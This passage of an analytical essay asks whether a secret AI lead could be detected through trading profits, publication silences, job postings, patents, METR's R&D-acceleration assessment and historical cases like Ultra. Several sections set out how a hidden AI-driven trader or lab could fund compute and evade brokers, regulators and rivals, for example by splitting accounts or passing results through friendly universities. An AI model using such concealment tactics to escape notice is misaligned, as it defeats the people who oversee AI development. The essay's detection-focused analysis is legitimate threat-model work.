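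*The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes the rule as arguably one of the most robust regularities found in the past 30 years. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested it on the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. The average exponent across all liquid stocks was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for a perfect square root. The rule also held for each of the 1,293 most active traders individually, despite their different strategies. Researchers still don't agree on why it holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

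Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5 percent. The share's daily volatility is 2 percent, investors trade $1 billion of it a day, and c is 1. If the trader pays the full impact on the whole order,

profit = order size × (0.5% − 2% × √(order size ÷ $1 billion))

| Order size | Price movement | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33% | $46,000 |
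| $50 million | 0.45% | $26,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$132,000 |

The most profitable order is about $28 million. Its price impact takes up two thirds of the edge, leaving the trader about $46,000. Having more money to trade doesn't help beyond that point, but better forecasts do, because the maximum profit grows with the cube of the edge. An AI that could predict a rise of 1 percent would make about $370,000, eight times as much.

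Profit is proportional to 1/c², so the result depends heavily on c. Sato and Kanazawa found an average c of 0.84 across stocks, which would raise the profit to $65,000. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for a bias in the method. A c of 0.34 would raise the profit to about $400,000.

The example also assumes that the trader pays the final price on every share. In practice, as *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes, impact grows with the square root of the amount bought so far, so someone who buys gradually pays on average only two thirds of the final impact. The most profitable order is then $62.5 million, and the profit is $104,000. But the example ignores the cost of selling the shares. If selling cost as much as buying, the original $46,000 profit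 would shrink to less than $12,000.

If the AI made $46,000 trading each of 1,000 assets on each of 250 trading days, it would earn $11.6 billion a year. This assumes that every asset trades $1 billion a day, that the edge never fades as competitors adapt, and that one day's trades don't make the next day's prices worse for the trader. The trader would also have to buy $28 billion of assets every day. If the forecasting errors were independent, it would lose money on only about one day a year, and any broker who saw that record would wonder how the trader did it.

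### The best traders on record

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, comes closest to that record. It earned 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2021, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge*. At that rate, $10 billion left in the fund would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance never tried this. Its founder, Jim Simons, believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large, Fortune (2024) reports. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion. A 66 percent return on that is about $6.6 billion a year.

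Jane Street, a New York firm that trades its own money, earns much more. Its trading revenue in 2025 was $39.6 billion, more than Goldman Sachs's or JPMorgan's, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. By mid-August 2026, its trading revenue for the year had already passed $40 billion, despite a loss of about $15 billion in July. Not all of this revenue comes from forecasting. Jane Street is a market maker, which earns small margins by standing ready to buy and sell, and its revenue includes gains on long-term investments in companies such as Anthropic.

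A frontier data center costs tens of billions of dollars. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the roughly 400,000 chips at Stargate Abilene would cost $20 billion, before the buildings and power supply. Medallion's profits would pay for the chips in three years, while a hidden trader making $1 billion a year would need 20. To pay for such a site within a year or so, an AI would have to become one of the most profitable traders in the world, and many people would have a chance to notice.

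### Who would notice

The firms on the other side of the trades would notice first, because they would lose money, but they might not know to whom. Vasaikar took anonymous data on Apple shares from 20 trading days and grouped the trades into 1,012 likely large orders. The price moved in the direction of the order in 86 percent of them, compared with about half when he assigned the directions at random. Anyone who buys the data can therefore detect that somebody is buying heavily. But the method combines different traders who buy at the same time, so it can't attribute the order to anyone.

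Brokers and lenders know who their customers are. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on AI, had borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI suppliers. In July 2026, after the shares fell, its brokers and lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold about $16 billion of stock to the investment firm Citadel within 24 hours, according to 李, in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. The press reported the sale the next day.

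Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, explained its losses to lenders while refinancing its debt, and newspapers reported the losses within days. The firm was willing to pay much more for private loans so that it could disclose less publicly, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*. A hidden trader could avoid lenders by using only its own money, but it would grow more slowly.

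Position reports are slower. Large investment managers in the United States must publish most of their listed shareholdings, but only after each quarter ends. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* described purchases the fund had made before October. Someone who closes every position by evening would have almost nothing to report. Tax authorities learn of profits even later and normally keep the information confidential. A tax return shows how much a trader made but not how, and a government trading through its own fund may owe no tax.

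A trader could split its orders among several accounts so that no single broker sees all of them, but this would not reduce the market impact, which depends on the total order. Exchanges and regulators can link accounts through their owners or the timing of their trades. In September 2026, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused two related firms of using alternating trades to distort prices, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

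### Jane Street in India

SEBI's case against Jane Street shows that a very large trading profit can escape public attention for over a year. *Jane Street curbed in India after $4.3 billion trading gain* (Vishnoi, Hu and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that the firm made about $4.3 billion in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The public learned of the profits when a court fight with Millennium Management, another firm, revealed that Jane Street had earned $1 billion from Indian equity derivatives. LatestLY dates the first media reports to April 2024, so the public took at least 15 months to notice. The reports helped trigger SEBI's investigation.

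On July 3, 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. Moneylife's *Jane Street Accused of Massively Rigging India’s Derivatives Market* (2025) describes the alleged trades of January 17, 2024. In the morning, Jane Street bought about $515 million of the banks' shares and futures, which raised the index, and used options to place a much larger bet that the index would fall. It then sold the shares and futures, which pushed the index down. The firm lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $87 million on the options.

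If SEBI is right, Jane Street used its market impact deliberately, paying to move prices in a small market to profit in a much bigger one. Turnover in the options that day was 353 times turnover in the shares. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that Jane Street's trades often made up more than 20 percent of the value traded in several bank shares. By the square-root law with a c of 1, buying a fifth of a day's volume moves the price by nearly half of a typical day's change.

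SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and ordered it to deposit about $570 million, the amount it had allegedly gained unlawfully. The firm deposited the money on July 14, and SEBI lifted the ban a week later. Jane Street disputes the findings. In September 2026, it told an appeals tribunal that surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). On October 21, *Jane Street appeal* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the tribunal had reserved its order on whether SEBI must hand over more trading records, and that SEBI considered the matter still under investigation.

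The authorities had access to Jane Street's trades in the exchange's records well before the lawsuit, but it took a dispute between two competitors to draw attention to them. SEBI wrote in its order, quoted in Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*, that Jane Street consistently ran what appeared to be "by far the largest risks" on expiry days.

The alleged unlawful gains were also only 13 percent of what Jane Street made in India. A regulator would have much less reason to investigate a trader who earned the other 87 percent by forecasting well. The case did not show whether AI had made the profits possible, which is what a rival state would most want to know.

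### AI traders so far

Public tests of AI traders have been small. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two weeks, four of them had lost money, and the winner, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, had gained about 22 percent. Two weeks is far too short to tell skill from luck. A very good trader, whose average yearly profit equals one standard deviation of its yearly results, needs about four years before that average is two standard errors above zero. The models are also more than a year old now.

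Evidence from 2026 is indirect. Jane Street took in $16.1 billion in revenue in the first quarter, according to PPC Land (2026). In an internal note from August, quoted by Doherty and colleagues, Jane Street partner Turner Batty wrote that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". Better AI may be part of the reason, but Batty also mentioned strong market volumes, which help any market maker.

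Anyone with a profitable AI trader has good reason not to enter it in a public contest, since competitors could learn from its trades. Poor results in these contests are therefore weak evidence about the best private systems.

### Would prices give the lead away?

Prices could reveal a hidden AI lead even if nobody identified the trader. In the worked example, the trader's buying moves the share price two thirds of the way to the AI's forecast. But that move is only 0.33 percent, and the share typically moves 2 percent a day, so nobody would notice it. Signs of an AI lead are more likely to appear in prices that depend on the whole economy or on AI, such as interest rates and the share prices of chip suppliers.

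Economists expect interest rates to rise when people expect to be much richer, because they then have less reason to save. A standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If γ is 1 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2 to 10 percent a year, the real interest rate should rise by 8 percentage points. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have used this reasoning to argue that low rates show that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

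Interest rates can respond only to what investors believe, however, and a well-hidden lead would not change their beliefs. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that even around public advances, the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024, long-term US rates unexpectedly fell on average. An observer who saw rates move would struggle to tell what investors had learned about AI, if anything.

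Chipmakers' shares react more strongly to news about AI. In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in one day, as investors worried that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found a way to build good models with fewer chips. DeepSeek had released its model a week earlier, so even a public advance took days to affect the price. A lead based on better algorithms could therefore lower chipmakers' shares, although an observer might expect an AI breakthrough to raise them. If the lead came from buying more chips, the shares would probably rise.

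Chip share prices also move a lot for other reasons. Some of the shares most exposed to AI lost about half their value in July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, in a month when at least one large fund had to sell quickly. A secret buyer who pushed up the price of the same shares by 10 percent over several months would be very hard to notice.

Even a very large profit on AI shares doesn't show that the buyer has secret knowledge. The fund Situational Awareness gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026, before its July losses, by betting on ideas that Aschenbrenner had published in a 165-page essay two years earlier.

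## Do hiring, publications, patents and discoveries reveal a research lead?

Scientists normally publish important discoveries, so rivals may notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum. He found that nothing on fission had been published in Britain, the United States or Germany for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and suggested that the Soviet Union start its own program.

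Flyorov was right about the Americans, but the silence began before their bomb project. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in spring 1939 to persuade colleagues in several countries to hold back their results, but failed when a French team insisted on publishing. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what appeared. The physicists did this themselves, while the government's uranium committee did almost nothing. The United States began its full-scale bomb project only in 1942, so anyone who inferred from the silence in summer 1940 that such a project existed would have been wrong.

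It was also less accurate about Germany, which had a fission program but never tried to build a bomb on an industrial scale. After war broke out in 1939, German scientists withheld papers on anything remotely military, so their silence was weak evidence about fission in particular.

Flyorov could infer that the Americans had a secret, but not what it was. One withheld result was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Breit's committee allowed the publication of papers it considered harmless. If it had kept a steady supply of these in print, Flyorov might not have noticed that anything was being withheld.

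### Why AI companies publish less

Companies' share of AI research has fallen since about 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 percent in 2020, but that the share then fell to roughly 9.5 percent. At five AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and was lower by 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

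Companies' share of AI papers can fall even if they don't write fewer papers. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found an unprecedented surge in AI papers after the release of ChatGPT, with universities writing the most. A company that published only as much as before would therefore have lost share.

There is better evidence that companies reveal less about their models than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators, gave OpenAI 35 points, down from 49 a year earlier. Meta's score also fell, and the company released its Llama 4 models without a technical report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their largest systems, or how long the training took.

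Ordinary business reasons explain most of this secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites observers who noted that developers became secretive when their models became economically useful. Competitors in different positions also became secretive at about the same time. Meta's secrecy can't have been a sign that it was ahead, because Llama 4 trailed the best models of its day.

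Outsiders still can't rule out that a company is hiding a bigger lead. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports Reuters' finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A company with a hidden lead would want the same control and could give the same reason. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that outsiders can rarely tell when companies publish only favorable findings without seeing internal records.

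### Signs of more than commercial caution

A company protecting trade secrets hides its methods but advertises what its products can do, whereas a secret weapons project would hide both. If a company stopped reporting results in one field, such as materials for rocket engines, but kept advertising its results in others, that would therefore be more suspicious than secrecy about methods alone.

Universities are a useful comparison because most of their researchers have no product to protect and need publications for their careers. Szilard recognized that young physicists needed to publish, and suggested extra pay for those who gave it up. AI companies already pay their researchers very well, so an employee who publishes nothing is unremarkable. If university papers on a narrow topic stopped within a few months in several countries at once, commercial caution would be a poor explanation.

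But this sign appears only if scientists who used to publish stop doing so. If a company's AI systems do the research, it may not need to recruit the field's established experts, who would then keep publishing as usual.

Travel restrictions on researchers are weak evidence of a research lead. In early 2025 American news outlets reported that China had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These measures suggest that China considered the researchers valuable, or feared that they would be recruited or arrested abroad. But a year later, CAISI still estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier.

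### Job advertisements and job moves

Companies that say little about their plans still have to advertise for staff. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined openings at the leading developers in March 2026. Fifteen advertisements suggested that OpenAI was developing a battery-powered portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Two hires in Singapore pointed toward manufacturing. OpenAI also had seven openings in robotics, while Google DeepMind had nine and appeared to be working on a humanoid robot.

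The advertisements reveal much less about research. Only 12 percent of Anthropic's openings and 7 percent of OpenAI's were in research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them for researchers. A company whose AI did much of its research might well have few such openings, but growth in sales hiring could also explain the low share. Within a year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, which would shrink the share of research even if the companies hired as many researchers as before.

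Changes in job advertisements over time are probably more informative than a single survey. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements, so an analyst who becomes suspicious can look up when a new kind of job first appeared. The archive can't show how many people a company hired, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A company can also fill sensitive jobs through personal contacts or contractors, without advertising them. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who prepare training data, work that other developers tend to outsource or recruit for less visibly.

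Famous researchers can't change employers quietly. The Information (2026) reported on June 17 that Noam Shazeer, whose work at Google underpins current language models, was joining OpenAI. John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic at about the same time, according to Zero G Talent's *Anthropic's John Jumper hire and Claude Code blitz*, a recruiter's blog post. Such moves may show where well-informed people expect the best work to be done, but they may also reflect pay or a quarrel. Researchers who leave also take knowledge with them, which tends to shrink the old employer's lead.

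A well-known researcher who leaves a laboratory and doesn't reappear anywhere would be closer to what Flyorov noticed. Most such people have probably retired or joined an unannounced start-up. If ten researchers from the same specialty disappeared within a few months, that would be harder to explain this way.

### How soon a discovery becomes public

If a laboratory does discover something important, how soon outsiders can learn of it depends on the kind of discovery.

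| Discovery | First public trace | Typical delay | Can the owner prevent the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or software | Publication or release | Hours to weeks, if the owner wants | Yes |
| Patented invention | Published application | About 18 months after filing | Yes, by not filing or through a secrecy order |
| Drug | Registered trial | Often years | Not if it wants to sell the drug in major markets |

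Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. An application that a developer first filed on October 26, 2026 would therefore stay unpublished until about April 2028. If the developer's lead was eight months, the follower would have matched its AI long before it could read the application. American applicants can also ask the patent office not to publish an application that they don't file abroad, and it then becomes public only if they receive the patent. A company can avoid publication altogether by keeping the invention a trade secret.

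Governments can also keep patents secret. In the 1930s Szilard patented his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction and, according to Weart, persuaded the British government to declare the patent secret. In the United States, the patent office issues secrecy orders when a defense agency considers an invention dangerous to disclose. It had just over 6,000 in effect at the end of fiscal year 2022, slightly more than a year earlier. The total includes orders that are decades old, so a few dozen new ones for inventions made with AI would hardly change it. An increase of several hundred would show up in the next annual count, but the count doesn't show what the inventions are.

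Published patents are also a poor measure of who leads in AI. Stanford HAI reports that China leads in papers, citations and patent grants, but that the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

Drugs take longer to reach the market, but their developers disclose signs of progress before then. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, began the work that led to rentosertib around 2019. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico chose the compound in early 2021, and the first trials in people followed within about a year. In June 2025 it published results from a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Regulators normally require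 larger trials before approving a drug.

Anyone who followed trial registers could have seen rentosertib listed years before those results. An AI that greatly accelerated drug discovery would likewise increase the number of new trials well before the number of approvals. But developers do not have to disclose in a trial register how they discovered a compound. Outsiders know that AI was involved in this case because Insilico advertises it.

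### Two refutations in October

Mathematical proofs need no trials, and in October 2026 two companies produced nearly the same one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer must decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for the problem needs, in the worst case, at least

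time = 2^(c × n)

for some fixed c greater than zero. On October 26 OpenAI published an algorithm that, apart from a much smaller factor, needs

time = 2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below c × n for every c, however small, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic then released its own paper, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core of its algorithm on October 16. The companies reached the result independently, according to Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026).

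The publication dates are weak evidence of who was ahead, because a company with an unpublished result has a strong incentive to release it once a competitor announces the same thing. The dates of discovery would be better evidence, but OpenAI's is unknown. The file name of its paper contains the date October 25, which may only be the day someone finished the manuscript.

An earlier release narrows the range. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). The files Fortnow linked were dated September 23 to October 2, so OpenAI had held them for between four days and two weeks. Assuming OpenAI would have included the refutation if it had been ready, its model probably made the discovery between early October and October 25. That is within about two weeks of Anthropic's discovery, and either company could have been first.

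How much a near tie reveals depends on how much luck affects the date of a discovery. Suppose that each company's date varies by chance with a standard deviation of two months, independently of the other's. The chance that they finish within two weeks of each other is then

- 14 percent if neither is ahead,
- 8 percent if one is three months ahead,
- 1.5 percent if one is six months ahead.

Under these invented assumptions, the tie is fairly strong evidence against a six-month lead but hardly any against a three-month one. The two companies' dates may also not be independent, because OpenAI's first release could have prompted Anthropic to try similar problems. And the tie was on a single problem; nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the other 372 its model could have solved.

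The case is better evidence about unreleased models. On October 21, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems" as OpenAI's unreleased model. He was comparing a model he could use with one he knew only from its results. Five days earlier, a Claude model he couldn't use had found the way to refute a famous hypothesis, but Anthropic had not yet announced it. Anthropic may simply have been checking the proof, but the delay shows that a company can keep a major discovery quiet for at least ten days.

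Evaluators who compare released models would miss such a difference, because the gap between laboratories may be larger or smaller than the gap between their products. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes concern inside both companies about models the public has never used, so the best released model is only a lower bound on what its developer can do.

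### Testing for a burst

An analyst might hope to spot a hidden improvement in AI from an unusual number of discoveries. The first step is to estimate how many to expect. If discoveries arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least k in a given period is

chance = 1 − e^(−λ) × [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

where λ is the expected number. Suppose a company usually files four patents a quarter in some field and then files ten. The chance of ten or more is 0.8 percent, which looks suspicious. But an analyst who watches 500 such companies would see about 16 quarters like this every year without any of them having changed.

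Whether OpenAI's results in mathematics show an unusual increase depends on whether the analyst counts problems or announcements. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, mentions one problem that OpenAI solved in May, ten in August and the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That makes 12 problems in five months, or 2.4 a month, and at that rate 372 in a single release can't be chance. But the 12 came in three announcements, or 0.6 a month. October had two announcements, and at a rate of 0.6, two or more would occur in 12 percent of months.

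The two counts measure different things. OpenAI clearly became able to solve far more problems, but outsiders can't date the improvement to October, because the company decided when to publish. They also can't tell how much of it came from a better model. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10 percent of the problems it received, so it must have tried more than 3,700. A company that had previously tried only a hundred could have greatly increased its count just by spending more on computing. To measure the improvement in the model, an analyst would need to compare success rates on problems of similar difficulty.

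Totals for science as a whole are even less sensitive. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds that the number of papers per active author on a large preprint server has grown smoothly, with no jump since late 2022. It cautions that the mix of authors has changed, so newcomers who write less could be hiding a rise among some other authors. If an AI made one laboratory ten times as productive, the increase would not be noticeable in such a total unless the laboratory was very large.

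### Whose AI made the discovery?

A few years ago, a sudden run of discoveries made with AI would have pointed to one of a handful of laboratories, but many more researchers now have access to strong models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would offer free access to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. Some of them will make discoveries that their governments and universities could not have made with their own AI, and those discoveries will not be evidence of who leads in AI.

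Analysts can partly correct for this by giving the same problem to the best public models. If those solve it at modest cost, the discoverer didn't need a secret AI. If they fail, the discoverer may have had a better model, but may also have had more computing power or an exceptionally good scientist. The test has to use models that haven't seen the answer, which becomes difficult soon after publication. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, so a model with internet access could have looked up a proof.

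Widespread use of public models also helps a leader hide where its results come from. A government could pass an important result to a friendly university, whose researchers could truthfully say they had used a public model to check it and write it up. Their colleagues would have no particular reason to suspect another source, especially if such papers were routine.

### Discoveries for show

OpenAI gave up little of practical value when it published its refutation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of the algorithm's two versions does anything cleverer than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such an input. The result matters greatly to theorists, but nobody can use the algorithm to plan deliveries or break a code.

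Solving famous open problems is a convenient way to display a lead because everyone knows that people had failed to solve them. The company can also manage how it releases the results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to organize groups to study its October 26 results and advise on how to release them. Rivals can learn from such results that the company has a very capable model, but not what else the model has found.

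Other discoveries become visible when their owner uses them. A company can't sell a new drug without showing regulators what it is, and competitors can buy a better battery and take it apart. They may not learn how the company makes it or whether AI designed it, but they will know that it exists. To keep a product hidden for longer, the owner has to put off selling it.

A faster method of breaking encryption would be most valuable to an owner who never published it, because others would change their codes once they learned of it. A flaw in widely used software or a better way to predict share prices would also lose value if published. An analyst who judges a lead by published discoveries will therefore see many theorems but few of the results that a government or trader would most want to exploit.

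## Which uses of AI leave no physical trace?

AI models run on chips that need power and cooling, so every use of AI leaves a physical trace. But satellite images and power meters can't show whether the chips are being used to read intercepted messages or to answer customers' questions. Outsiders therefore have to infer purely cognitive uses from their results.

| Use | What the leader gains | What outsiders might notice | Can they attribute it to AI? |
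|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Better models sooner | Benchmark scores above the trend | Barely, even with the company's data |
| Intelligence analysis | Knowledge of a rival's plans | The leader is too often in the right place | Rarely, since spies or sensors could explain it |
| Planning and negotiating | Better terms and timing | A long run of good deals | Almost never |
| Persuasion | Votes, donations, support | Slanted answers, shifts in opinion | Often, if the AI is a public chatbot |
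| Cyber operations | Secrets, money, means of sabotage | Alarms, stolen data, outages | Sometimes, through the company that supplied the model |

### A speed-up inside one company

When AI speeds up AI research, the lead grows. The best evidence that this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear goals and gradable answers. METR also considered 1.3 or 3 times the old pace possible, and not everyone on its team agreed on a doubling, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

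METR relied on data that outsiders never see. From August 12 to October 29, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on staffing, training compute and AI use. They also had benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

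The public can't check the rest because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted items.

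Public evidence supported the same conclusion, but less clearly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in that jump to human research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public risk report of August 2026. A confidential version left open whether the speed-up was already higher, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold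 by mid-July.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more. On November 11, six days after METR's assessment, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend on the public index. If the speed-up began around October 2025, outsiders learned its rough size from Anthropic about 11 months later and saw independent evidence after about 13 months. METR's access did little to shorten the lag, but its evidence was firmer than Epoch AI's, because a single model above the trend could be another one-time jump.

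METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so an analyst who watched Anthropic's data centers and counted its chips would have had no reason to suspect it.

The change was probably also much larger inside the company than its models suggest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, researchers must improve their methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

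speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up in labor)

and the researchers' labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that about ten times is needed by now, because the easier improvements are used up. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and in May METR had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. But if Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold change in the work appears outside as a twofold change in the product.

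METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while Anthropic's employees don't agree on a share. A rival who had only the released models would find it even harder to separate AI's contribution from that of good researchers.

All this happened at a company that cooperated. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A developer with something to hide could refuse such visits and delay its releases. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because the best models already solve most of the tasks in many of them. Two weeks after the assessment, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that public models' progress was becoming harder to measure.

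### How Ultra stayed secret

A country could use AI for intelligence analysis, to learn what a rival is about to do. AI could read millions of intercepted messages, or infer troop movements from scattered public data. The rival can notice only that its opponent keeps acting as if it knew the rival's plans. Germany was in this position during the Second World War, when the Allies gathered intelligence they called Ultra by reading many of the messages Germany encrypted with its Enigma machines.

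British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, first read wartime Enigma messages in early 1940. At the peak, nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations. Most of the public learned of the resulting intelligence, known as Ultra, only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former officer who had organized its distribution, published *The Ultra Secret*. French and Polish authors had revealed parts of the story a little earlier. The project therefore stayed hidden from most of the public for about 34 years.

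The Allies protected Ultra by giving the Germans other explanations for Allied successes. Commanders were not supposed to act on a decrypted message unless the enemy could plausibly attribute the action to another source. In the Mediterranean, the British would send an aircraft to fly within sight of a convoy whose route they already knew. The convoy's crews blamed the aircraft for the attack that followed, and the airmen often didn't know why they had been sent there.

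The British sometimes also passed up targets. In June 1941, decrypted messages revealed the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because sinking them all would have looked suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance.

The Germans did notice, and their navy investigated several times during the war whether the enemy was reading its messages. Each time it concluded that Enigma was safe. The investigators, who belonged to the service responsible for the ciphers, reasoned that Enigma had far too many settings for anyone to try. That was true, but the codebreakers guessed phrases that a message probably contained and used machines to rule out most of the settings. The Germans accepted that the Allies might have captured a list of settings, but such lists soon expired.

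The other explanations were also plausible, because the Allies did have airborne radar and could locate a U-boat from its radio transmissions. In 1943 a captured British airman told his interrogators that aircraft homed in on faint emissions from the U-boats' own radar-warning receivers. This was false, but the German navy believed it and ordered crews to switch the receivers off. In the terms used for the Syrian reactor, the Germans detected an Allied advantage but did not identify its source.

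Even a vague suspicion could harm the Allies. In February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months. A state whose advantage came from AI analysis might be less vulnerable to such suspicion, because a rival that can change its ciphers still can't easily stop an AI from drawing conclusions from shipping records and satellite images.

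### How many wins look suspicious?

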